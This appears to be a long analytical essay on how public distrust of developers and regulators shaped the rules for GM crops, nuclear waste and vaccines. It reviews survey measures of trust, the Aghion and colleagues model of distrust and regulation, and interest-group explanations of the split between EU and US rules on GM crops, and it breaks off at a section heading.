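# How public distrust of technology developers has shaped the regulation of GM crops, nuclear waste and vaccines, and what may recur with AI

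## Trust, regulation and the three cases in outline

Public distrust of a technology's developer is a widespread expectation that the company or government body behind the technology will mislead or harm people. This distrust matters for regulation because most people cannot check a new technology for themselves. A shopper cannot test maize flour for altered genes, and a parent cannot rerun a vaccine trial. People depend on what developers and officials tell them, and when they stop believing it, they may want the state to step in.

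Many people distrusted the organisations behind genetically modified (GM) crops, nuclear waste sites and vaccines, and governments responded in very different ways. European governments stopped approving new GM crops for several years. The US Congress chose a mountain in Nevada for a nuclear waste repository, which has never opened. US law protects vaccine makers from most injury lawsuits, while states require vaccination for school. Governments now face a similar problem with frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models.

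### What trust and distrust mean

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from trustworthiness, which is a property of a person or body. People can therefore fail to trust a company that deserves it, or trust one that will let them down. Trusting someone means accepting being vulnerable to them and relying on them to be able and willing to do a particular thing, so a farmer may trust a seed company to sell seed that grows but not to publish an unwelcome safety test.

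Distrust is the expectation that an actor will mislead or harm you. It is more than a lack of trust, since someone who has never heard of a regulator neither trusts nor distrusts it. It also doesn't require a belief in malice, because you can distrust people for being careless. People sometimes have to rely on those they distrust, and then they try to keep them at a distance. A household near a waste site is in that position much more than a shopper who can buy another brand.

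Past some point, the more closely you watch and constrain someone, the less you are trusting them. Regulation can therefore partly replace trust in a developer. Food inspection, for example, lets people eat the products of a company they have little trust in. But this works only if people trust the inspectors, so distrust of a regulator is a different problem from distrust of a company, and probably harder to fix.

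Trust or distrust can also be reasonable on the evidence and still turn out to be mistaken. People may have had good grounds to distrust a developer whose product was safe. The product's safety therefore doesn't settle whether their distrust was foolish, though people arguing about these cases often assume it does.

### The product, its developer and its regulator

Larson, Clarke and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring trust in vaccination*, reviewed the research on trust in vaccines and distinguished trust in the product, the provider and the policy-maker. The provider is the doctor or nurse who gives the injection, so the manufacturer has no category of its own. Separating trust in the product, its developer and its regulator is more useful for comparing technologies.

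Strictly speaking, people do not distrust products. An alarm clock that breaks disappoints its owner but does not betray them, and doubts about a GM tomato are likewise a judgement about whether it is safe or worth having. In practice, that judgement depends heavily on whom we trust. Most of us know about a vaccine only what others have told us, and Larson and colleagues accordingly treat trust in information as part of trust in its source.

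Developers and regulators can each lose trust in two ways. Larson and colleagues draw on a model in which "social trust" depends on whether people think an actor shares their values, and "confidence" depends on how well it has performed. An agency might keep its reputation for good science while people come to believe it cares mostly about industry.

In *Trust*, a reference entry based on the most cited recent articles, Devine and van der Meer (2026) regard separating the objects of trust as a theoretical tool, not an empirical requirement. The separation is useful for regulation because distrust of each object calls for a different remedy. More testing may satisfy someone who doubts only the product, but it will do little for someone who thinks the developer hides its test results. A new rule will do little for someone who thinks the agency enforcing it works for the industry.

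### How surveys measure trust

One common way to measure trust is the confidence scale. In the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of US adults, interviewers name an institution and ask how much confidence the respondent has in the people running it: a great deal, only some, or hardly any. Smith (1993), in *A comparison of Two Confidence Scales*, compared this question with a five-point scale that the same survey included in 1991. The name used for an institution affected the answers. Respondents expressed less confidence in "organized religion" than in "churches and religious organizations". Their confidence in the "executive branch" varied with their party and presidential vote, while their confidence in "government departments" did not. A fall in confidence in "the government" may therefore reflect opinions of the president. Smith still found that the two scales agreed fairly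 well, and thought the answers were meaningful despite the effects of wording.

A second method is to ask whether an actor is doing a good job. For the European Commission's *Europeans and Biotechnology in 2010*, interviewers asked whether various groups were "doing a good job for society", with separate items for industry developing biotechnology products, national governments regulating them, and the European Union making laws on them, so developers can be compared with regulators. The analysts took "a good job" to mean that the actor was both competent and socially responsible, and used the item as a proxy for trust. The proxy can fail because a respondent could think that seed companies do useful work and still expect them to hide a bad result.

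The same analysts calculated a "trust surplus" by dropping everyone who answered "don't know", then subtracting the percentage saying "not a good job" from the percentage saying "good job". If 40 people in 100 say "good job", 20 say "not a good job" and 40 don't know, the surplus is 40/60 minus 20/60, or 33 points. A country that splits 60, 30 and 10 also scores 33, though far more of its people have a view. The index works for tracking opinion among people who have one, but it doesn't show how many people answered "don't know".

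Other surveys measure trust in named sources. *The role of trust in HPV vaccine uptake* reproduces an item from the US Health Information National Trends Survey on how much respondents would trust health information from a doctor or other health professional, with answers from "a lot" to "not at all". This is closer to everyday trust than a confidence scale, but it covers only whether people believe what a source tells them, not whether they expect the source to act in their interest.

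All these questions leave respondents to decide what trust means, as Devine and van der Meer point out, and most never specify what the actor is supposed to do. Low scores are especially hard to interpret because the untrusting end of a scale mixes people who are merely sceptical with people who believe that an institution behaves unethically, according to King's College London's *Measuring trust in social surveys*. *Beyond Trust*, which draws on surveys in 11 countries and focus groups in eight, found that trust, mistrust and distrust are distinct attitudes, and that a sizeable minority of people have no coherent attitude of this kind. If distrust means expecting to be misled or harmed, "low trust" results probably overstate it.

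Survey answers are also a weak guide to behaviour. King's College London cites the philosopher Onora O'Neill, who argues that low trust scores may reveal a "culture of suspicion" in which people keep relying on the institutions they complain about. Vaccination is a partial exception. Larson and colleagues found that people who trusted the health system were consistently more likely to get vaccinated, although many of the studies they reviewed measured trust with a single question and most did not define it.

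Two gaps in opinion surveys matter most for the histories of regulation. A survey taken at one moment cannot show whether distrust came before a rule or a controversy. *Revisiting the Transatlantic Divergence over GMOs* (Stephan, 2012) suggests that people may come to distrust the officials who handle GM crops because they already find the crops unacceptable. Nor can any opinion survey show whether an actor deserved trust, which requires records of what the actor did, such as inspection reports, court files and internal memos.

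### What a regulatory outcome can be

A regulatory outcome is whatever the state ends up doing about a technology. The main forms are:

- **Approving.** Officials let the product onto the market, sometimes after a full review and sometimes after little more than a notification.
- **Restricting.** They ban the product, or allow it on conditions such as monitoring after release.
- **Delaying.** They stop taking decisions. When approvals halt in practice without a law that forbids them, the result is a de facto moratorium.
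- **Labelling.** Sellers must tell buyers what is in the product or how they made it.
- **Compelling use.** The state requires people to accept the product, often as a condition of something else, such as a school place.
- **Changing who is liable.** Lawmakers decide who pays when something goes wrong. A liability shield limits lawsuits against the makers, often with a public compensation fund in exchange.

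Governments can also change who takes the decision, for example by creating a new agency or giving a local government a veto.

Whether distrust makes rules stricter depends on whom the rules are supposed to bind. The word "stricter" describes bans well enough but fits most other measures badly. A liability shield reduces the manufacturer's legal risk. A vaccine requirement is strict towards parents, and it can coexist with demanding safety tests for the company. Delaying a waste repository is also hard to call strict or lenient, because the waste stays wherever it already is.

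### The three cases

Scientists make GM crops by directly altering a plant's DNA to give it a useful trait, such as resistance to insects or tolerance of a weedkiller. Seed and chemical companies developed most of them, led by the US firm Monsanto, which the German company Bayer later bought. In the United States, three existing agencies oversee GM crops: the Department of Agriculture, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). In the European Union, the European Food Safety Authority assesses the risks, and the European Commission and the member states decide whether to approve them.

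Nuclear waste here means mainly the spent fuel from power reactors, which stays dangerously radioactive for many thousands of years. The US plan was to bury it deep under Yucca Mountain in Nevada. The developer was the Department of Energy, responsible for studying the site and for designing and running the repository. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission decides whether to license such a repository, and the EPA sets the radiation limits.

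"Developer" here has to cover any public or private body that makes or promotes a technology, because the developer in the nuclear waste case was the Department of Energy, a federal agency. Nevadans who distrusted it distrusted part of the federal government, and the regulators were part of the same government.

Vaccines prepare the immune system to fight a disease before a person catches it. Most go to healthy people, many of them small children. Drug companies make them, but governments buy, recommend and sometimes require them, so the state is a promoter here as well. In the United States the FDA licenses vaccines and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommends them. The Institute of Medicine's *Vaccine Safety Research, Data Access, and Public Trust* (2005) explains that the two agencies share responsibility for monitoring safety, partly through a database that the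 CDC and private health plans began building in 1991. Each state decides which vaccines its schools require.

| Case | Date | Decision or position |
|---|---|---|
| GM crops | 1986 | The White House assigns GM products to existing US agencies under existing laws |
| | 1990 | The European Community requires approval before anyone releases a GM organism |
| | 1994 | The FDA clears the Flavr Savr tomato for sale |
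| | 1998–2004 | The EU approves no new GM crops: a de facto moratorium |
| | 2003 | The EU adopts new rules on authorising, labelling and tracing GM food |
| | 2006 | A World Trade Organization panel rules against the EU over its handling of approvals |
| | 2015 | The EU lets member states ban GM cultivation on their own territory |
| | 2016 | Congress passes a national law on disclosing GM ingredients |
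| | Late 2026 | US farmers grow GM maize, soybeans and cotton on a vast scale; EU farmers grow one GM maize, mostly in Spain |
| Nuclear waste | 1982 | Congress orders the Department of Energy to find repository sites |
| | 1987 | Congress tells the department to study only Yucca Mountain |
| | 2002 | Nevada's governor objects to the site and Congress overrides him |
| | 2008 | The department applies for a licence |
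| | 2010 | The department moves to withdraw the application |
| | 2012 | A presidential commission recommends consent-based siting, in which a host community must agree |
| | Late 2026 | No US repository for commercial spent fuel is open, and most of the fuel remains at reactor sites |
| Vaccines | 1905 | The US Supreme Court upholds the power of states to compel vaccination |
| | 1971 | The US government ends routine smallpox vaccination of children, judging the vaccine riskier than the disease |
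| | 1986 | Congress creates a liability shield and a compensation fund for childhood vaccines |
| | 2011 | The Supreme Court reads the shield as barring lawsuits over vaccine design |
| | 2015 | California ends personal-belief exemptions from school vaccine rules |
| | 2025 | The US health secretary dismisses every member of the CDC's vaccine advisory committee |
| | Late 2026 | The 1986 shield remains in law, and states still set school requirements |

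### Four views of the link

There are four competing explanations of how distrust affects outcomes like these. On the distrust-as-cause view, distrust of developers leads the public to demand strict rules, and governments supply them. On the interests-and-institutions view, organised groups and the design of political institutions determine the rules, and the groups can use distrust. On the misjudged-risk view, the public overestimated the dangers, and regulators responded to fear rather than evidence. On the earned-distrust view, the public reasonably judged how developers and regulators had behaved.

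The distrust-as-cause and interests-and-institutions views differ on what drives government decisions. The misjudged-risk and earned-distrust views differ on whether the public was sensible. Both of these could be partly right about the same case if a developer behaved badly but its product was safe.

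## The view that distrust of companies leads to strict rules

People who expect companies to cheat or pollute, and can't tell which ones are honest, will probably want the state to restrict them all. Politicians who need their votes then have a reason to do so. On this view, European governments stopped approving GM crops because Europeans expected seed companies to mislead or harm them.

The most careful version of the argument is about business in general. In *Regulation and Distrust*, Aghion, Algan and colleagues (2010) built a mathematical model of how distrust and regulation reinforce each other and tested it on surveys from dozens of countries. They wanted to know why people who live under bad governments so often want more government intervention.

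### How the model works

People in the model are either "civic", meaning that they treat strangers decently, or "uncivic". Events happen in this order:

1. Families bring up their children to be civic or uncivic. Either upbringing is free.
2. People find out how productive they would be in business. Their productivity is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, while routine work produces 0. An uncivic person who goes into business also imposes a harm, e, on everyone, for example by polluting or selling dangerous goods. A civic person in business does no harm.
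3. Voters choose whether to restrict entry into business.
4. If they restrict it, officials enforce the rule. The officials come from the same population, so the same share of them is uncivic, and they cannot see which applicants are civic. A civic official turns everyone away. An uncivic official admits anyone who pays a bribe.

Call the civic share of the population α. Without restrictions, everyone goes into business and produces 1/2 on average, while the uncivic share, 1 − α, does harm e. Net output per person is therefore

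A = 1/2 − (1 − α)e

With restrictions, a business opens only when an uncivic applicant meets an uncivic official, which happens with probability (1 − α)². The official asks for the bribe that earns him most. If he asks for b, only applicants who would produce more than b will pay, and they make up a fraction 1 − b of the uncivic. His takings depend on b(1 − b), which peaks at b = 1/2. Half of the uncivic applicants are productive enough to pay that, and those who pay produce 3/4 on average. Net output becomes

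R = ((1 − α)²/2)(3/4 − e)

Voters restrict entry whenever R is greater than A. If e = 0.75, R is zero whatever the civic share α, because the harm each bribe-payer does exactly cancels what he produces on average. Voters then restrict entry when A falls below zero, which happens once (1 − α) × 0.75 exceeds 1/2, or when fewer than a third of people are civic. If e = 1, they restrict entry when fewer than about 46% are civic.

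These formulas come from Aghion and colleagues' 2008 draft. In the published article, they give civic entrepreneurs a tiny productivity bonus, ε, to break ties. They also assume that the harm, e, is greater than 1, because for smaller harms society would do better to charge every business an entry fee equal to the harm than to ban entry. The example with e = 0.75 therefore shows the mechanism but falls outside the published model, and e = 1 is on its boundary. For e = 1.5, which is well within the model, the threshold is about 63% if ε is negligible.

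| Harm e | Voters restrict entry if the civic share is below | Net output if nobody is civic, without restrictions | Net output if nobody is civic, with restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 33% | −0.25 | 0 |
| 1 | 46% | −0.5 | −0.125 |
| 1.5 | 63% | −1 | −0.375 |

### Why people want rules from officials they think corrupt

In the bottom row of the table, everyone is uncivic, including all the officials. The rules are thoroughly corrupt and people know it. They still lose much less with the rules than without them, because the bribe keeps out the half of applicants who would have produced the least and done just as much harm as anyone else. As Aghion and colleagues put it, "Government is bad, but business is worse." Net output is still negative, and a complete ban would raise it to zero, so people in this society also want more control than they already have.

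Distrust is also self-fulfilling in the model. Where the state restricts entry, an uncivic upbringing is an advantage, since uncivic people can pay bribes to enter business and take them as officials. Where it doesn't, civic people have a slight edge because of ε. Society therefore settles into one of two stable states, in which either everyone is civic and there are no restrictions, or everyone is uncivic and voters support heavy ones.

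An approval process for GM crops resembles a rule that limits which firms can enter a market. A regulator who can't distinguish a careful seed company from a careless one may hold back both, and voters who expect the worst of the industry may be content with that. The comparison fits nuclear waste much less well, because the developer was part of the same government that voters would have had to rely on to restrain it.

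### The evidence across countries

Aghion and colleagues measured distrust with the World Values Survey, in which interviewers ask whether "most people can be trusted" or whether you need to be very careful. They averaged each country's answers over four rounds between 1981 and 2003. Their main measure of regulation was the number of steps required to open a business legally in 1999.

Across 57 countries, distrust accounted for about a third of the variation in this measure (R² = 0.32, with the number of steps in logarithms). Nordic and English-speaking countries had high trust and few steps, while Mediterranean, Latin American and African countries typically had low trust and many steps. With controls for income, education and population, the estimates imply that a country where the share of people who distrust strangers is ten percentage points higher has about 15% more steps. Distrust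 of major companies and distrust of civil servants also predicted more steps. The result for civil servants is what you would expect if people want rules even from officials they distrust.

The link with employment law was weaker (R² = 0.11), partly because Finland, Norway and Sweden combine high trust with rigid rules on hiring and firing.

A country could have many rules for reasons unrelated to public demand, so Aghion and colleagues also looked at what people said they wanted. In surveys from 1990 and 1996, about 92% of Russians and 78% of Spaniards thought the government should control wages by law, compared with less than half of people in the Nordic and English-speaking countries. Countries with more distrust had more support for wage control (R² = 0.33), and countries with more support for it had more rigid employment law (R² = 0.39).

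The pattern also held between individuals in the same country. Among more than 70,000 respondents, those who distrusted strangers were more likely to call competition harmful and to want the government to take more responsibility. But the differences were small. People who distrusted companies scored about 0.4 points higher on a ten-point scale of hostility to competition. In a 2006 survey of formerly communist countries, people who distrusted foreign companies were about eight percentage points more likely to think that a planned economy could sometimes be preferable to a market one. Even people who distrusted their own government were about three points more likely to think so.

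These findings are correlations, which Aghion and colleagues regard as consistent with distrust causing regulation, not as proof. To establish the cause, they needed a factor that affects trust and affects regulation only through trust, and they couldn't find one. A country's legal history, for instance, might shape both. Countries with legal systems derived from French law have lower trust on average, and earlier research had linked that legal tradition to heavier regulation.

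They did find some evidence for the other half of the model, in which regulation affects trust. After communism collapsed, eastern European countries opened up business while trust was low, and the model implies that corruption, distrust and demand for control should have risen. In a later survey, 81% of households in the region reported more corruption than before. Hostility to competition and distrust of civil servants grew faster there than in richer countries. Distrust of strangers and of companies also seems to have grown faster, but those differences were not statistically significant.

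### Trust in companies compared with trust in the state

One objection to the model is that people who distrust strangers tend to distrust officials too, so it is unclear why they would give officials more power. Pitlik and Kouba (2014), in *Does social distrust always lead to a stronger support for government intervention?*, argued that support for intervention depends on whom people distrust more. They analysed more than 100,000 responses from 37 developed countries, measuring support on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines views on state ownership, government responsibility and competition.

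Support for intervention had no detectable relationship with distrust of strangers alone, but it did vary with the gap between trust in the state and trust in companies. Moving from complete trust in companies and none in the state to the reverse raised support by about 0.14. Even people who distrusted strangers wanted less intervention if they trusted companies more than the state. This contradicts the idea that distrustful people want more control no matter how corrupt they think the government is.

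However, when Pitlik and Kouba entered the two kinds of trust separately, trust in companies had roughly four times the effect of trust in the state, whose effect was barely distinguishable from zero. So people who distrust companies want more intervention almost regardless of what they think of officials, which is close to what Aghion and colleagues had claimed. But general distrust does not work as a stand-in for distrust of business.

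Czeglédi (2022), in *Why does the confidence in companies*, ran similar comparisons separately for 289 national surveys in 113 countries. On average, people with more confidence in companies wanted less regulation, while confidence in the government made no consistent difference. Czeglédi suggests that many people judge real companies against a government they imagine will do its job, an error economists call the nirvana fallacy. In the model, by contrast, people weigh a bad government against worse businesses and choose sensibly. He also found that confidence in companies had a stronger effect in countries with a more individualist culture, which he takes as support for his interpretation.

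The effect he found is modest. A typical difference in confidence in companies mattered about as much as the difference between having only secondary education and some higher education. The relationship was negative and statistically significant in only 125 of the 289 surveys.

Distrust could lead some people to demand heavy regulation and others to want almost none. Pitlik and Rode (2019), in *Radical Distrust*, used data on up to 190,000 people in 68 democracies and found that people who trust others hold more moderate views on government intervention.

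### Distrust of industry and opposition to GM food

The risk researcher Michael Siegrist surveyed about a thousand people in Switzerland for a study of gene technology published in 2000. He proposed that trust in the institutions that use the technology makes people see more benefit and less risk in it, and that these perceptions determine whether they accept it. The survey data fitted this model, so trust seems to affect acceptance indirectly, by influencing how people judge the technology.

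*U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2020) reviews Siegrist's work and several later studies. People who trust scientists and regulators are more accepting of GM food, while those who distrust the food and farming industry but trust environmental watchdogs are more likely to oppose it. Zhang and Dafoe consider distrust a "compelling explanation" for widespread opposition to GM food in developed countries. Similarly, they report that Americans with less confidence in the nanotechnology industry's business leaders see the technology as riskier.

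How much people trust industry compared with its critics also matters. *The “Trust Gap” Hypothesis* (Priest, Bonfadelli and Rusanen, 2003) combined a 1999 European survey with a 2000 telephone survey in the United States. People's education and knowledge of biotechnology were only weakly related to whether they wanted to encourage it. The paper attributed the difference between European and American reactions mainly to "trust gaps", or differences in how much people trusted the various actors involved. A European who trusts Greenpeace much more than Monsanto may well be hostile to GM crops even if he trusts Monsanto as much as an American does.

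Trust probably does not have a large effect on acceptance, though. The agricultural economist Harvey James (2006) called the evidence mixed, since surveys had found a positive but weak effect and experiments in 1994 and 1999 had found little or none. In Italy, trust predicted acceptance more weakly than perceived risks, perceived benefits, uncertainty or moral beliefs did. Even this weak link may exist partly because disliking GM food leads people to distrust.

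*Understanding Acceptance of Genome-Edited Crops and Foods* (2026) surveyed a representative sample of Italian adults about genome editing, in which scientists make targeted changes to a plant's own DNA. People who trusted science more had more favourable attitudes to genome editing, and people with favourable attitudes were more willing to buy the food. But among people with equally favourable attitudes, those who trusted science more were slightly less willing to buy it. Trust in science is different from trust in companies, so this study can't show what effect distrust of a seed company has.

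The link also does not appear for every technology. In June 2018 Zhang and Dafoe surveyed 2,000 Americans and found that people's trust in the organisations developing and managing AI did not predict their support for developing it.

### Problems for the view

The cross-country data on rules cover the paperwork for opening a business and the difficulty of firing workers, not product safety. How strictly a country regulates one area is a poor guide to how strictly it regulates the other. Denmark and the United States both have high trust and make it easy to start a company, yet the EU rules on GM crops that apply in Denmark are much stricter than the American ones.

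The correlation also fails among poor countries. Aghion and colleagues attribute this partly to former communist countries that combined high distrust with light regulation. They argue that these countries were still moving towards a stable state when the data were collected. This explanation is reasonable for countries that had just abandoned central planning, and the rise in corruption and in demand for control supports it. But the same explanation could excuse any country that doesn't fit, unless someone can say beforehand how long the adjustment should take.

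The Nordic countries are harder for the model to explain. Their people are among the most trusting in the world, which implies little demand for restrictions. Yet surveys have found consumers in Denmark and Norway more negative than average about GM food, according to HortiDaily's *EU consumers less negative about GMOs than previously believed*, a trade-press article on Swedish research. Danes don't seem to distrust the officials involved either. The Technical University of Denmark's *Danes' food choices are shaped by price, taste and trust* (2025) reports that 90% of Danes trust what national authorities tell them about food risks, compared with 70% across the EU.

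Defenders of the view can reasonably reply that people may trust their neighbours and their food agency while distrusting foreign seed companies. Pitlik and Kouba's results suggest that people who trust the state more than companies want the most intervention. Strict rules would then come from distrust of developers, perhaps with some help from trust in the regulator. I think this substantially revises the view, because general distrust is no longer part of the explanation, and most of the cross-country evidence on rules no longer supports it.

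Changes over time don't fit this view neatly either. According to a 2015 review, *Public Acceptance of Plant Biotechnology and GM Crops*, trust in the biotechnology industry rose noticeably in Europe between 2005 and 2010, from a low base. The EU did not then relax its rules, and in 2015 it let member states ban GM cultivation on their own territory. Rules may outlast the opinions that produced them, but in that case current distrust isn't keeping them in place.

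The step from public demand to law is probably the weakest part of the argument. Aghion and colleagues assume that voting produces the policy that is best for society as a whole. Most voters have never chosen a party for its position on seed approvals, and a government that hears from farmers, seed companies and campaigners every week may have little idea what the rest of the public wants.

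## The view that interest groups and institutions decide the rules

People who hold this view think the organised groups that officials meet regularly have far more say over the rules than the wider public does. They look at which groups have organised, what each stands to gain or lose, and how many places in the political system give it a chance to win. They think public distrust affects the rules when one of these groups can use it.

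Food labelling in the United States fits this view well. Kreibohm (2013), in *Who's Afraid of GMOs?*, cites polls from 2010 and 2011 in which 93% and 96% of Americans wanted labels on GM food, yet no national law required them when she wrote. In 2008 Monsanto spent $8.8 million on lobbying, more than 200 times as much as the National Organic Coalition. Monsanto and other biotech firms later spent more than $45 million advertising against a 2012 California ballot measure to require labels, and the measure failed.

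The polls probably overstate how much people cared. According to Stephan, only 1–2% of Americans named GM ingredients as a top concern when asked open questions about food labels. The $45 million also went on persuading voters, so the companies clearly didn't think they could ignore public opinion.

### Why small groups usually beat large ones

Suppose that a lax rule is worth €2 million a year to each of five seed companies and costs each of 20 million shoppers €1. Together, the shoppers lose twice as much as the companies gain. But each company has good reason to spend several hundred thousand euros on lobbyists, while a shopper has little reason to spend even an hour opposing the rule. Her help will almost certainly not decide whether a campaign succeeds, and she will benefit from its success whether or not she helped. If most shoppers reason this way, nobody runs the campaign. The five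 companies can avoid this problem because each can see whether the others are paying their share.

The economist Mancur Olson made this argument, the core of collective action theory, famous in the 1960s. Farm Foundation (2005), a US agricultural policy organisation, traces a lobby's power to its resources, how similar its members' interests are, and how well it can control their actions. A trade association of large firms usually does well on all three, while consumers do badly.

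The people who might benefit from GM food are just as hard to organise. Bernauer (2003), in *Genes, Trade, and Regulation*, cites an estimate that growing GM maize and soybeans worldwide would cut maize prices by at most 4.9% and soybean prices by 1.7%. Few people would campaign for savings that small, so seed companies had no consumer movement on their side.

On this reasoning, industry should nearly always beat consumer and environmental groups, but in Europe it lost. Bernauer attributes this to public outrage, which he defines as negative views of the technology combined with low trust in the agencies that regulate it. Outrage makes organising easier. Angry people get some satisfaction from protesting even if it changes nothing, so they are less tempted to leave the work to others. Campaigners also spend less to get their attention, and shoppers can join a boycott simply by buying another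 brand.

This account therefore includes distrust of regulators by definition, whereas the survey evidence for the view that distrust caused the rules mostly showed distrust of companies.

### How opponents of GM crops won in Europe and lost in the United States

The best-known application of this theory to GM crops is *Technological revolution meets policy and the market*, by the political scientists Thomas Bernauer and Erika Meins (2003). It explains the difference between European and American rules by how well supporters and opponents of GM crops could organise and by where governments took the decisions.

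In Europe, campaigns by environmental and consumer groups split the producers. Biotech firms wanted to sell GM seed, but food processors and supermarkets feared losing customers. A few large chains dominated food retailing, which made them easy targets for a boycott. European farms and grain handlers were small and numerous, so it was fairly easy to keep GM and conventional crops apart. Processors and retailers moved towards supporting stricter rules, and many farmers turned against a crop they might not be able to sell.

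American producers stayed united. US retailers were less concentrated and faced weaker campaigns, and farmers took up the new seeds quickly. By 2009, 91% of US soybeans and 85% of US maize were GM varieties, so stricter rules would have hurt most growers of either crop. Farmers worried about losing export markets, which could have set them against the biotech firms, but Bernauer thinks higher government subsidies eased this conflict.

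The political systems also gave opponents very different chances. EU countries share a single market, but in many areas they can set stricter health and environmental rules than the common minimum. Bernauer describes a "ratcheting up" that works like this:

1. Governments with hostile publics restrict GM products at home.
2. National rules now differ, which threatens trade in farm goods within the single market.
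3. The European Commission and the governments that favour GM crops want a common rule. Around half the member states have strong public support for strict regulation, so a lax common rule cannot pass.
4. The governments that favour GM crops accept a stricter rule, because they think a disrupted market would cost them more.

The cycle can then repeat. Divided authority makes rules hard to relax, because a minority of sceptical governments can block a change, but it didn't stop the rules from getting stricter.

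Opponents of GM crops also had allies inside governments. Green parties joined governing coalitions in France, Germany, Belgium, Italy and Finland in the late 1990s, as Kreibohm points out, and their seats in the European Parliament rose from 23 to 38 between 1994 and 1999. Proportional representation helped them win seats in several of these countries, though not in France. Timing also helped the opponents, since Seifert (2006), in *Synchronised national publics as functional equivalent of an integrated European public*, found that several member states had intense controversies over GM food at almost the same time, so many governments turned against the technology together.

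In the United States, three federal agencies made nearly all the decisions about GM crops, and states had little legal power to set stricter rules. Bernauer calls this "centralized laxity". Groups that failed to persuade the agencies had few other bodies to appeal to. Bernauer expected rules to tighten slowly even if public pressure grew, probably starting when a large state required labels and so forced farmers elsewhere to adapt.

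### Why national character is a poor explanation

David Vogel, a political scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argues in The Regulatory Review's *The Politics of Precaution* (2012) that American health, safety and environmental rules were generally stricter than European ones between 1960 and 1990, and that the reverse has been true since about 1990. In earlier work he ended the period of American strictness in the mid-1980s. Vogel's account is the most useful evidence against the view that the same difference exists because Europeans are cautious about new technology and Americans are not.

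Vogel gives American examples in the Scholars Strategy Network's *How the United States Became a Regulatory Laggard*. The United States adopted the world's strictest standards for approving new drugs in 1962, and in 1970 it became the first country to impose stringent controls on car emissions. It began restricting lead in petrol in 1975 and banned non-essential uses of ozone-depleting chemicals from 1978. In the same period the EPA banned the pesticides aldrin and dieldrin, while British officials, using the same evidence, allowed them. After 1990 the EU usually acted first, for instance by banning antibiotics in animal feed and by tightening its rules on chemicals in 2005.

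A fixed national character can't explain a reversal within a few decades. Vogel attributes it to changes in politics:

- Public pressure for new rules grew in Europe and eased in the United States.
- US Republicans turned against environmental regulation in the 1990s, while European conservatives often supported it. Sweden, Finland and Austria, which all favoured strict standards, joined the EU in 1995.
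- American agencies increasingly had to produce strong evidence of harm before they could act. European officials could use the precautionary principle, which allows them to restrict or delay a technology while its risks are uncertain.

Vogel treats GM crops as one instance of a much wider change, so his account competes with that of Bernauer and Meins. If he is right, the structure of the grocery trade matters less than they think, since the EU also became stricter about products that no supermarket sells. Politicians, legal procedures and public pressure are important in both accounts.

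The legal scholar Jonathan Wiener thinks Vogel generalises too much. According to Kreibohm, Wiener's view is that each side is more precautionary about some risks than others. For example, the EU is stricter on GM crops and beef hormones, and the United States was stricter on the risk of mad cow disease in donated blood. This objection weakens the claim of a general reversal, but it doesn't support explanations based on national character, because people who are cautious by nature would be expected to be cautious about blood as well.

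Vogel's evidence leaves room for a narrower cultural explanation. Europeans may care more about food and farming in particular, and Stephan argues that moral values and cultural identity made them receptive to campaigns against GM crops. Vogel answers that Americans would have been less permissive if GM crops had arrived in the 1970s, citing polls to argue that their trust in private companies rose during the 1980s and 1990s. Nobody can test the claim about the 1970s, but the polls do suggest that a technology's reception depends partly on when it appears.

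### Whether Europe was protecting its own producers

A cruder version of this view is that European rules on GM crops were protectionism, with safety as the excuse. Zilberman, Graff and colleagues make the most plausible case for it in *The Political Economy of Biotechnology* (2015). GM crops that resist insects or tolerate a weedkiller replace some of the chemicals farmers buy. Around 2000, sales of farm chemicals fell by about 10% as farmers spent the money on GM seed instead. The chemical companies that lost sales were mostly European, and the firms making GM seed were mostly American.

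The trade pattern also looks suspicious. The US share of the EU's maize imports fell from 86% in 1995 to 12% in 1999, largely because the United States had approved eleven GM varieties and the EU only four. American exporters lost about $200 million a year.

However, European farmers gained little from this, as Vogel has argued. The EU grew nearly all the maize it needed, so its maize farmers had little need for protection. It grew only 6–12% of the soybeans it used, mostly as animal feed, and had to import the rest, so any rule that made imported feed more expensive hurt European livestock farmers. American soybean exports to Europe did fall, from $2.6 billion to $1 billion, but the US Department of Agriculture attributed most of the drop between 1997 and 1998 to cheaper beans from Argentina, many of which were also GM.

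European companies lost as well. Novartis, Rhône-Poulenc, AgrEvo and Zeneca had all developed GM crops and had as much trouble selling them in Europe as Monsanto did. In France, where farmers have a lot of political influence, the seed industry and the main farmers' union supported the sale of insect-resistant maize in 1996. Similarly, when the EU banned beef hormones in 1989, European firms made most of the hormones that European farmers had used, and their trade association opposed the ban. Beef imports did not fall, because Argentina, Brazil and Australia replaced the United States and Canada as suppliers.

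Kreibohm disagrees about the farmers, arguing that they benefited from weaker American competition and that their opposition helped shape EU policy. They may well have gained something on maize, but probably not much, since by her own figures the EU grew only 6% of the world's maize and 1% of its soybeans during the moratorium. She also says that farmers avoided GM crops partly for fear of a consumer backlash, in which case public hostility came before their opposition.

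Producers can nevertheless come to defend a rule they never asked for. Swinnen and Vandemoortele (2011), in *On Butterflies and Frankenstein*, built a mathematical model of how this could happen. Governments choose between allowing a cheap production method that consumers dislike and insisting on an expensive one. If s is the level of the standard, the cost of making one unit is

c = bs² + a(s − s₋₁)²

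where s₋₁ is the standard in the previous period and a and b are positive constants. The second term is the cost of switching methods.

Suppose the expensive method has s = 2 and the cheap one has s = 1, with b = 1 and a = 0.5. Suppose also that a temporary scare leads country A to keep the expensive method while country B allows the cheap one. The scare then ends, and people in both countries have the same preferences.

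| Decision in country A after the scare | Unit cost for A's producers | Unit cost for B's producers, before transport |
|---|---|---|
| Allow the cheap method | 1.5 | 1 |
| Keep the ban | 4 | 4.5 |

Allowing the cheap method would reduce everyone's costs, but B's producers have already paid to switch and could undercut A's producers in A's own market if transport costs less than 0.5 per unit. The ban gives A's producers the advantage, so they lobby to keep it. If they have enough influence, the ban outlasts the scare that caused it.

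This could explain why EU rules did not relax when Europeans' trust in the biotechnology industry recovered somewhat after 2005. But in the model only producers lobby, so environmental groups play no part, and firms and governments consider only the current period. A seed company that plans ten years ahead might prefer to pay the switching cost.

### Who wanted the trade dispute

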